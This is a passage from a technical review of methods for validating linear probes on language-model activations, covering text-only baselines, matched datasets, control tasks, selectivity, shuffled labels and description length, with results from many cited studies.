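The activations contained a little information about individual attempts. A probe trained on differences between attempts at the same problem scored 0.490 at the fourth token and 0.556 at the 32nd. With a separate probe for each problem, most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

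A separate experiment by Bulut is less conclusive. Adding features of the first 512 tokens to a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain, −0.054 to 0.167, includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

### Predicting success before the model answers

Difficulty is a confound only when a probe is meant to detect something else. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict difficulty itself from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. They compared these probes with two text-only baselines: the number of words in the question and a TF-IDF classifier.

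One dataset of competition problems had difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with these ratings, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for TF-IDF and 0.15 for length. Correlations with the model's own success rate were lower for the probes (0.40 to 0.64) and TF-IDF (0.25 to 0.47), but higher for length (0.19 to 0.30).

In most tests, the probes were also better at predicting whether a model would solve a problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, against 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. For a DeepSeek model on coding problems, TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81.

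The probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success on maths problems less well when the model was set to reason more. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest. These figures average three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems. The model got only two of those wrong at the highest setting, so part of the fall may be noise. However, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, on a test set of almost 3,000 problems.

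The activations therefore contain information about difficulty that word counts and length don't capture. It is less clear whether this amounts to self-knowledge. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probes predicted a model's failures better than the human ratings did, so the probes detected more than what students find hard. But some problems may be hard for language models in general, and a capable text encoder might recognise those too. A stricter test would check whether a model's activations predict its own success better than another model's activations do.

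These results are compatible with Bulut's. If difficulty can be decoded before the model starts generating, a probe on the first few tokens may only be detecting it again. Bulut therefore names a probe of this kind as a stronger baseline than the text features in the 512-token experiment.

For some uses, a probe only needs to track difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five model configurations, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On a standard set of maths problems, this routing matched the accuracy of the best configuration at about 70% lower cost.

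## Text-only baselines and matched data

A text-only baseline measures how well one could predict the labels without the model. The researcher trains a classifier on the text, or on simple counts from it, and compares its score with the probe's. In the studies above, classifiers trained on word counts scored close to the probes on SelfAware but well below them on human ratings of difficulty.

No single baseline covers every cue, so it makes sense to train several:

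| Baseline | Input | Cues it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens or characters | Longer texts in one class | Everything else |
| Numerals | Number of numerals | A missing quantity | Which quantity is missing |
| TF-IDF | Weighted count of each word | Typical vocabulary | Word order |
| Sentence embedding | Vector from a small, separate encoder | Topic, style, synonyms | Whatever the small encoder does not represent |

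Each baseline should use the same training and test items as the probe. The researcher then reports the probe's gain over the best of them:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{probe}} - \max_b A_b$$

where $A$ is accuracy or AUROC on held-out data and $b$ runs over the baselines.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used this procedure on 784 factual questions. The strictest of four baselines used the question's text, its domain and a rough difficulty category. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Text features alone reached about 95%, because nearly all of those questions name a year. A probe for whether the model would answer correctly gained only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline, and did 2.5 points worse than that baseline on obscure questions. But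 a probe that separated refusals from wrong answers gained 7.4 points.

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one, so small gains call for caution. Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, and notes that this makes the expected gain slightly positive even if the activations add nothing. After a test with shuffled labels, Kazei advises against treating gains of about one point as evidence.

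### Hypothesis-only and question-only baselines

The idea comes from research on natural language inference, where a system gets two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset of this kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) found that a simple classifier could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the writers had different wording habits for each label. For instance, one writer contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by adding "not", saying that she is not taking money for them. For hypotheses that were neither implied nor contradicted, writers often added a purpose, such as that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family.

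In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a classifier given both sentences reached 88.3% accuracy on SNLI, and one given only the hypothesis reached 69.4%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the hypotheses, and that a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses works better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. This matters for probing because language models now write many of the datasets.

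Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the same check on question answering, giving systems only the question or only the passage. With the passage alone, systems scored above 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 tasks in one dataset. Partial inputs were less effective on SQuAD, the predecessor of SQuAD 2.0.

These baselines rest on an argument that *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) spells out: the label should depend on both sentences, so one sentence should not be enough to predict it. The argument doesn't carry over directly to probing, because a text-only baseline usually gets the whole text, which often does determine the label. A baseline that was itself a capable language model might match the probe on any concept, and that would not be evidence against the probe. A match only counts against the probe if the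 baseline is too simple to compute the concept from the text.

### A word-only floor for letter counts

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found that matching a dataset on one cue can leave others in place. They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as how many times the letter "a" appears in "cat". They compared a probe at the last token of the prompt with a word-only floor, the best score among predictors that use the word's length, the set of letters it contains, the letter in question, or a combination of these. They left out any predictor that determines the answer, such as the set of letters when the question is how many different letters a word has.

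On the original data, the probe for letter counts beat its text-only baseline in only 2 of the 16 models. This was because the words had been selected by how many times a given letter appeared in them, and a word that contains the same letter three times is usually long. Length alone therefore predicted the count with 43.9% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer.

They then used equal numbers of examples for every combination of length and count. Length stopped being useful, but the floor was still 61%, because two other cues remained:

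- The letter in question predicted the count with 46% accuracy. About half of the questions with the answer three asked about "e".
- The number of repeated letters predicted it with 59% accuracy. If a word has no repeated letters, the answer can only be one.

The final design also fixes the number of repeated letters at two (the word's length minus its number of different letters). Within each combination of length and count, it draws the letter in question evenly from letters that occur with every count at that length. For example, "puppet", "letter" and "eleven" each have six letters, four of them different, but "e" occurs once in the first, twice in the second and three times in the third. Length, repetition and the letter in question then predicted the count no better than always giving the most common answer. The floor fell to 40.4%, the score of the baseline that used the set of letters.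 The probes beat this floor in 14 of the 16 models when the prompt included three worked examples, and in all 16 when it included none.

The models were the same throughout, so the failures on the original data did not mean that their activations lacked information about letter counts. The text-only baseline scored so high on that data that the comparison could not detect that information.

A floor can also show that a weaker comparison overstates a signal. Acharya and colleagues placed words in sentences that contained no question about them, then trained a probe at the end of each sentence to predict the word's last letter. The probe kept half of the signal found when the model was asked for the last letter if measured against the most common answer, but none of it if measured against the word-only floor.

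### Pairs of exactly equal length

If the suspected cue is a number, a researcher can compare only items with the same value. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, did this in a study of the number of propositions (separate units of meaning) in a sentence. They trained linear probes on the output of three sentence encoders to predict this number for Wikipedia sentences that human annotators had divided into propositions.

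Longer sentences tend to contain more propositions. On 539 test sentences, the number of tokens had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human count of propositions. Two of the three probes did worse, at 0.768 and 0.789, and the third did slightly better, at 0.827. By this measure, the probes seem to offer almost no improvement over counting tokens.

Li and colleagues then took all 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts. They checked how often each probe gave the higher estimate to the sentence with more propositions. Token count can't order these pairs. The probes ordered 67% to 71% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues also removed the part that length predicts from both the probe's estimate and the human count, and the remainders still correlated at 0.40 to 0.49.

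The first comparison was misleading partly because there was little room for improvement. Two human annotators correlated at only 0.735, so a score above 0.8 against the reference count was already high. The probes also had to estimate the effect of length from the embeddings, while the baseline had the exact token count.

Exact matching rules out only the cue that is matched. If two sentences each have 20 tokens, the one with more commas and uses of "and" probably contains more propositions. Li and colleagues tested two other simple counts on the matched pairs, one based on parts of speech and one on predicates, and neither beat chance. But they did not train a classifier on counts of individual words, which could have used the count of "and".

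Matching also discards most of the data. The 539 sentences form 144,991 pairs, of which about 1.6% are matched. Matching on several cues at once would leave far fewer, which is why Acharya and colleagues had to restrict their final dataset to words of six to nine letters and counts of one to three.

### Test sets with misleading words

A researcher can also leave the training data alone and build test items whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* includes 220 such requests. The study classifies requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as a calculation, and whether they change anything in the world. In one misleading request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

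On ordinary test requests, probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best text-only baseline. On the misleading requests, the probes scored 58% to 62%, and the best baseline scored 38.6%. The probes' lead grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24.

Some of that growth follows from the design, because misleading wording will hurt any classifier that uses only the wording. The drop in the probes' own accuracy is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on whether a request needs processing fell from 97% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The misleading requests may be harder, but a drop this large would also be expected if the probe relied on a mixture of the concept and the cue. Accuracy on whether a request changes anything in the world was much higher on the misleading requests, at 97%. However, the study defines this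 label by the verbs in the request, so "book a hotel" counts as a change and "find a hotel" does not. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording.

The safety benchmark XSTest applies the same principle to harmful requests. It contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words occur in both classes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on types of prompt absent from their training data. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only baseline, which used sequences of three to five characters, and 0.51 for prompt length.

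Tsatsos also applied the same probes and baselines to OR-Bench, a separate collection in which some harmless prompts sound dangerous. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the baseline 0.64, a lead of 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts as unsafe. The probes evidently respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds, which was not apparent from the XSTest results alone.

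The lead on XSTest may also reflect a weak baseline. A TF-IDF classifier has to learn the weight of every word from the labelled examples. If "kill" occurs in the training prompts but "strangle" does not, the classifier has no weight for "strangle". A language model has already learned from its training text that the two words are related, and a probe can use this. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so the probe's advantage could be large. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Lee and Kondor found that a TF-IDF classifier for toxic comments had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Tsatsos did not test a baseline with sentence embeddings, which would also have accounted for synonyms.

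### Known and unknown facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, controlled for length and popularity when probing whether a model knows a fact. They took facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked each model about each fact eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct. For the probing experiment, it counted as unknown only if all eight were wrong. They then trained linear probes on 5,000 facts, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Known and unknown facts were equally common in Arabic and in English, so a probe could not use the language of a question to predict its label.

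Neither question length nor the fact's popularity comes close to explaining the probe's results. The probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.58, and popularity, based on page views, at most 0.60. When Aijaz and colleagues matched known and unknown questions by length, the probe on the 31B model still scored 0.831.

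The topic of the question might explain more than length does. The facts come from 13 domains, and a model may know many facts about geography and few about poetry. Aijaz and colleagues did not balance the labels within domains or report a baseline based on word counts or sentence embeddings. Seo and colleagues found that the question alone can predict many of a model's errors, so the true gain here could be much smaller than the comparison with length suggests.

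Llama's higher score could also come partly from the probe detecting that the model is about to decline to answer. Llama gave an "I don't know" type of answer to 51.5% of the unknown facts in Arabic, compared with about 5% for the Gemma models, so the probe could identify many unknown facts this way.

### Why an embedding-layer baseline can fail

As another control, Aijaz and colleagues probed the embedding layer at the last token. The probe scored about 0.5, which they count as evidence against surface cues, but it would have scored 0.5 however many cues the questions contained.

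In the embedding layer of models like these, a token's vector depends only on which token it is:

$$h_T^{(0)} = E[x_T]$$

Here $x_T$ is the last token of the prompt and $E$ is the embedding table. A chat prompt ends with the same marker whatever the question, so every question has the same vector at this position. The probe gives every question the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Slobodkin and colleagues' embedding baseline for answerability had a similar limitation.

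Information from the question first reaches the last token through attention. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward part of the layer, and using a single attention head, the first layer computes

$$h_T^{(1)} = E[x_T] + \sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t\, W E[x_t]$$

where the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one and $W$ is a fixed matrix. The sum is a weighted average of the words in the prompt. A probe's score can therefore jump from chance to roughly the level of a word-count classifier after a single layer, before the model has worked out anything about the answer.

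A more useful baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E[x_t] = \sum_{w} \frac{n_w}{T}\, E[w]$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs. This average depends only on the token frequencies, so a linear probe trained on it is itself a word-count classifier. The results in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) fit this closely. On a task with ten emotions, a probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5% accuracy and TF-IDF 54.6%, while a probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%.

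The choice of position matters just as much for spelling. Acharya and colleagues found that, at the word's own tokens, the embedding layer already held 73% of the signal for the last letter, measured above the word-only floor.

### What a gain over a baseline proves

When a probe beats a text-only baseline, the gain rules out cues the baseline could have used, but not cues it can't express. A linear classifier on word counts adds up one weight per word, so it can't make the effect of one word depend on another. It needs a negative weight for "not" to rank "good" above "not good", but a positive one to rank "not bad" above "bad", so it can't do both. Lee and Kondor found that probes beat TF-IDF by 13 points on sentiment (0.97 against 0.83 after rounding), and attributed this to negation, sarcasm and similar effects.

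Combining words correctly is part of the concept of sentiment. In other datasets, the same advantage could help a probe detect a confound, such as a difference in style between quiz questions and forum posts. Adding sentence embeddings or pairs of adjacent words to the baselines narrows the gap between them and the probe, but some features of style may still be easier to read from a large model's activations.

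Kazei's gain for refusals illustrates how a signal can be internal to the model without capturing the intended concept. Qwen3-1.7B began nearly all its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe had detected that the model was about to write this opening. No question-only baseline could fully predict the opening, but the signal is much narrower than an awareness of not knowing the answer, and Kazei interprets it the same way.

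A probe that fails to beat a baseline may still detect the concept. The cue-only probe and the concept probe in the first section both scored 90%, so the concept probe would have shown no gain over a baseline that used the cue. Scoring each probe only on the items that the baseline gets wrong can tell them apart, because only the concept probe would do well on those items.

A text-only baseline can also outperform a probe because the concept is usually expressed in fixed phrases. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares probes with word-based classifiers for identifying the steps in a model's written reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the word-based classifier was slightly better at recognising steps that break a problem into parts, because these tend to use the same expressions. This result does not show that the models fail to represent such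 steps.

In the extreme case, a baseline is already perfect, so a trained network can't beat it even if it has learned to compute the target. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) uses numbers written in base 8, where the remainder after division by 8 is the last digit. A classifier trained on the raw digits predicts the remainder perfectly, and so does one trained on the activations of a network with random weights. The trained network beat these baselines only on targets that combine several digits.

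## Control tasks and selectivity

Unlike a text-only baseline, which changes the classifier's input, a control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. The researcher assigns labels at random and measures how well a new probe of the same design can learn them. Random labels have no connection with grammar, truth or answerability, so a probe can succeed on them only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang devised the method for probes that predict a property of single words. It works well for that purpose, but it does not detect most confounds, and it adds almost nothing when a probe classifies whole questions or statements.

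### Random tags for words

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means deciding whether each word in a sentence is a singular noun, a past-tense verb, an adverb and so on. They used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a collection of hand-annotated English sentences with 45 possible tags. The control task depends on the notion of a word type. "The dog saw the cat" contains five words but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. The procedure has four steps:

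1. Draw a random tag for each word type, choosing common tags more often so that the overall mix matches the real data.
2. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its random tag, in the training and the test sentences alike. "Dog" might become a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the random tags and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

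$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units and can therefore learn much more complicated functions. The restricted versions in the last two rows have far smaller weight matrices or hidden layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
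| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

To get a random tag right, a probe has to identify the word an activation belongs to and recall that word's tag. The multilayer probes did this about 93% of the time. They could therefore have reached much of their 97.3% on the real tags by memorising each word's usual tag, though the comparison doesn't show that they did. The linear probe scored almost the same on the real tags with much less capacity to memorise, so there is no case for using the multilayer probes. Restricting the probes made them more selective and lowered their accuracy on the real tags by at most 0.2 points. Dropout, a popular technique that switches off random units during training, did not help the multilayer probes.

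A flexible probe can also predict a label by combining surface features. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, but the annotators had labeled it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe had learned separate signs of plurals and proper nouns and combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

### What low selectivity means

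Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from selectivity than this. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property, and that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe "has exploited spurious features". They recommend control tasks to distinguish the two cases.

Low selectivity is not a sign of a spurious feature. The linear and multilayer probes in the table used the same activations, sentences and tags, so any confounds in the data were the same for both. One still had nearly six times the selectivity of the other because the probes differed in how much they could memorise.

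Selectivity also depends on which activations are probed. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to about 65%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from second-layer activations, so a probe there relies less on word identity. If so, selectivity is lower on the first layer because words are easy to identify from its activations, not because the tags are flawed.

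A task can have negative selectivity without any spurious cue, simply because it is harder than memorising. When the multilayer probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, it scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a control with random rules such as "always choose the last word".

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into the same difficulty with a new method in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a short sequence of vectors, placed before the text, that made GPT-2 itself output the tag, instead of training a probe on its activations. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has no linguistic knowledge.

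| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Judged by selectivity, prompting looks the most prone to memorising, but on the untrained model it learned the least, barely beating a rule that always gives the most common tag (12.6%). The study resolves this contradiction by rejecting the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. That accuracy fell for every method when the model's weights were random, and for prompting it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. The untrained model isn't a clean measure of what prompting can memorise either, because the added vectors act through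 the model's layers, and random layers may interfere with them. But the fall does show that control accuracy depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can recognise the input from the activations.

### High selectivity with a confound

High selectivity is equally weak evidence that a probe has found the target concept. In the invented dataset, a numeral agrees with the label in 90% of questions, so a probe that detects only the numeral scores 90% on the real labels. A new probe trained on random labels scores 50% on held-out questions, so the selectivity is 40 points. A probe that detects answerability with 90% accuracy also has a selectivity of 40 points. The probe that detects a mixture of cue and concept has an accuracy of 95% and a selectivity of 45 points, the highest of the three.

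The same argument applies to confounds other than numerals. Control accuracy depends on the texts, the activations, the probe's design and the random draw, but not on the real labels, so it is fixed for a given dataset and kind of probe. Selectivity subtracts this fixed number from every probe's accuracy, which leaves their order unchanged. It therefore can't distinguish a confounded probe from a sound one when accuracy can't.

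Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raised a related objection for single words. They trained a probe to identify nearby words, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using the activation of one word in BERT, another 2018 language model. At the best layers, the probe identified the following word 62% of the time and the preceding word 51%. For words three places away, it was right about 15% of the time, compared with 6% before the model had mixed in any context.

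A probe for parts of speech has access to the neighbouring words. It could learn that a word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, even if the model has not represented grammar. A probe that uses the neighbours does better on the real tags but not on the random ones, which depend only on the word itself, so its selectivity rises. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that any claim to have found linguistic structure should first rule out this "context-only hypothesis". Control tasks do not rule it out, because they test only the probe's capacity to memorise.

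They also conclude that none of the other common baselines can rule it out, and doubt that any baseline could until the model itself is fully understood. This may be right about the general hypothesis, but a researcher with a particular cue in mind can test whether a probe follows it. For part-of-speech tags, it is also debatable whether the neighbouring words are a confound, since they are what make "walk" a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

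### Shuffled labels

Researchers who probe whole questions or statements often use a simpler control. They shuffle the real labels among the items and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe scores at chance, they count this as evidence that the original result was real.

Kamiński and colleagues shuffled the labels for all six of their models on all six answerability datasets, and the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 in every case. The TF-IDF classifier had scored 0.94 on two of those datasets, SelfAware and KUQ. Shuffling breaks the label's connection to the question's genre as thoroughly as its connection to answerability, so a probe that had learned only genre would also have passed this control. Kamiński and colleagues did not rely on the shuffled labels to exclude this possibility, so they also ran the word counts.

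Other papers infer more from chance accuracy on shuffled labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes to distinguish three states of the evidence available to a model that answers from retrieved documents. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models, and about 0.33 with shuffled labels, which is chance for three classes. The paper infers that the probes depend on "meaningful evidence-state labels". But probes could also pass this test by detecting document length, if it differed between the states. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) more accurately describes shuffled labels as a test of whether the probe depends on the association between labels and activations, and uses a separate TF-IDF baseline to measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

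Shuffling the labels is still useful because it catches mistakes in the procedure. If a researcher picks the best of 30 layers by test score, the best score on shuffled labels will also be somewhat above chance, and the amount above chance shows how much of the real score could come from picking the layer this way. Shuffled labels also revealed the bias in Du's distance score, which compared each answerable prompt with an average that included that prompt.

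### Texts that do not repeat

Control tasks for words work because words repeat. A probe that has memorised a random tag for "dog" in the training sentences gets it right when "dog" turns up in the test sentences. If $q$ is the share of test items that also occur in the training data, and $c$ is the accuracy from guessing, the best possible control accuracy is

$$A_{\text{control}}^{\max} = q + (1-q)\,c$$

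In ordinary text, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so $q$ is close to one. But whole questions and statements rarely recur, so $q$ is close to zero and the maximum control-task accuracy is about $c$. A probe that can memorise every training label would score at chance on the control task for new questions, and so would the simplest linear probe. Selectivity is then the accuracy on the real task minus a constant, such as 50 points for two balanced classes.

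For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) studies five variants of a vision-language model with a probe that predicts the answer, A to D, to questions about images. The control task assigns each question a random letter. Selectivity is above 25 points in all five variants, which the paper takes to show that the result is not an artefact of the kind of probe. But cross-validation tests each probe on questions absent from its training data, so control accuracy would be about 25% for any kind of probe. Selectivity should therefore be about the same as accuracy above chance, which the paper already reports as about 41 points for one variant with 66% accuracy.

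The random letters in that control were also equally common, while the real ones were not. The paper gives the entropy of the real answers as 1.267, compared with 1.386 for four equally common letters. Frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give a similar entropy of about 1.28. With those frequencies, a classifier that always answered with the most common letter would score 40% on the real labels and 25% on the control. Its selectivity would be 15 points without using the activations. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing the random tags in proportion to how often the real tags occur.

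Subtracting the control score can inflate a result if the measure can fall below zero. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models for twelve properties. Some of these, such as token frequency, are numeric, and for them selectivity is a difference in R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. If the test data share no types with the training data, a control probe will tend to predict worse than a constant would, so its R² will be negative and selectivity will exceed the score on the real task.

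In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, but not for classifying news articles by topic, because they held that control tasks don't apply to whole texts. For topic classification, they compared the probes with ones trained on the output of an untrained network. This controls for what a probe can learn from the words alone, at least as far as the untrained network preserves them.

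Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, reached the same conclusion about single words. They probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, with no word in both the training and test data. They argue that a control task would be pointless because memorised labels don't help with unseen words. This is correct, but it doesn't follow that the design ensures the results reflect genuine content in the activations, as they go on to say. For each letter they sampled words by count, which made length a useful cue in Acharya and colleagues' original data. Separating the training and test words does not remove that cue.

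### Random labels for the cue

Word identity is a cue to a word's part of speech, and Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each value of that cue a random label. Researchers can do the same with any other suspected cue. To control for length, for example, they can give every text of 12 tokens one random label and every text of 13 tokens another. The same lengths appear in the training and test data, so control accuracy can again rise above chance, but only if the probe can decode length from the activations.

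Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used controls of this kind for position. They wanted to find out which points in a model's written reasoning hold enough information to answer the question. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label.

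Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far the reasoning has progressed. Two controls measured this effect.

- The first gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Every activation at the 12th token might count as recovering, and every one at the 13th as failed. A probe can learn this only by working out the position.
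- The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the 12th token recover the answer, 30% still carry that label afterwards, but which ones is random. A probe can beat chance only by predicting the success rate at each position.

The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Labels shuffled within each position |
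|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The first control measures how well a probe can read position, and the second measures how much reading position would help it on the task. The two can differ widely. For Qwen, on a task about tracking three shuffled objects, the figures are 0.71 and 0.53, so position was easy to read but nearly useless. All 50 probes beat the second control, and on average position explains little of their success. The exception is multistep arithmetic in Llama, where position alone accounts for about 0.70 of the probe's 0.88.

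Neither control accounts for question difficulty. More of the activations for easier questions will recover the answer. Shuffling labels between questions destroys this pattern, so a probe that detected easy questions, much like the one in Bulut's study that mostly detected difficulty, would beat both controls. Shuffling labels within each question instead would show how much of the score can be explained by difficulty.

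*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the second idea to small tasks such as tracking nested brackets. It swaps whole label series between sequences, which leaves the mix of labels at each position unchanged. On the bracket task, control probes scored about 0.24, the score expected from position alone, while the real probes scored 1.000. This gap is too large for position alone to explain.

The result is harder to read when the cue is a strong one. In the numeral example, the second control would shuffle the labels among the questions with a numeral, and separately among those without. Each group keeps its split of 90 to 10, so a probe that detects numerals still scores 90% on the shuffled labels. For the three invented probes, this gives:

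| Probe | Accuracy | Selectivity, random labels | Selectivity, labels shuffled within cue | AUROC among questions with a numeral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 90% | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Concept, with errors spread evenly | 90% | 40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mixture of cue and concept | 95% | 45 | 5 | 0.75 |

Against a control based on the cue, the cue-only probe scores zero, but so does the concept probe. A probe can beat this control only by using more than the cue, and a sound probe with a moderate error rate may not beat it. The last column separates all three probes because it compares only questions that contain a numeral, where the cue can't help. Comparing dialogue states with the same turn number, or attempts at the same problem, also holds a surface cue constant.

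The first control assigns a random label to each value of the cue, so it suits cues with many values, such as length, topic or the city named in a statement. It does not work for a cue with only two values, such as whether a question contains a numeral, because the random labels would either match the cue, reverse it or be the same for every question. The second control, which shuffles labels within each value of the cue, fails when cue and label coincide completely, as benchmark and type of reasoning did in Sahoo and colleagues' study. All the labels within a benchmark were identical, so shuffling them would change nothing.

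### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed another way to take account of a probe's capacity in 2020. They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender must transmit the probe and then correct its mistakes, so the total is roughly

$$L = \sum_i -\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i) + K$$

where $p(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label and $K$ is the cost of describing the probe. This is its minimum description length. A property that a simple probe can read accurately has a short code.

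On many standard tests, probes scored almost as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, which suggested that the probes were learning the task themselves. Code length seemed to solve this problem, because it still differed clearly between the two networks when accuracy did not. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that much of the problem lay in the data. They examined 17 datasets that test for properties of words and phrases and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. By their count, a rule that only memorises training items covers 97% of the test words in one tagging dataset.

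They removed such items and tested ordinary probes again. On that dataset, a probe with one hidden layer had scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on a copy with random weights before the filtering. On the remaining items it scored 84% and 49%, so the gap grew from about 14 to 35 points without any change in the probe. But a linear probe that predicted whether two words in a sentence are grammatically linked showed almost no gap even after the filtering, scoring about 64% on BERT and 63% on the random copy.

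They also argue on theoretical grounds that, for a simple probe with $k$ weights and a large dataset of $n$ items, $K$ is approximately $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$, whichever network the activations come from. The term therefore cancels when one compares a trained network with a random one, leaving only the difference in how well the probe fits. They do not intend this as a general criticism of description length, and the argument applies less to complex probes or small datasets.

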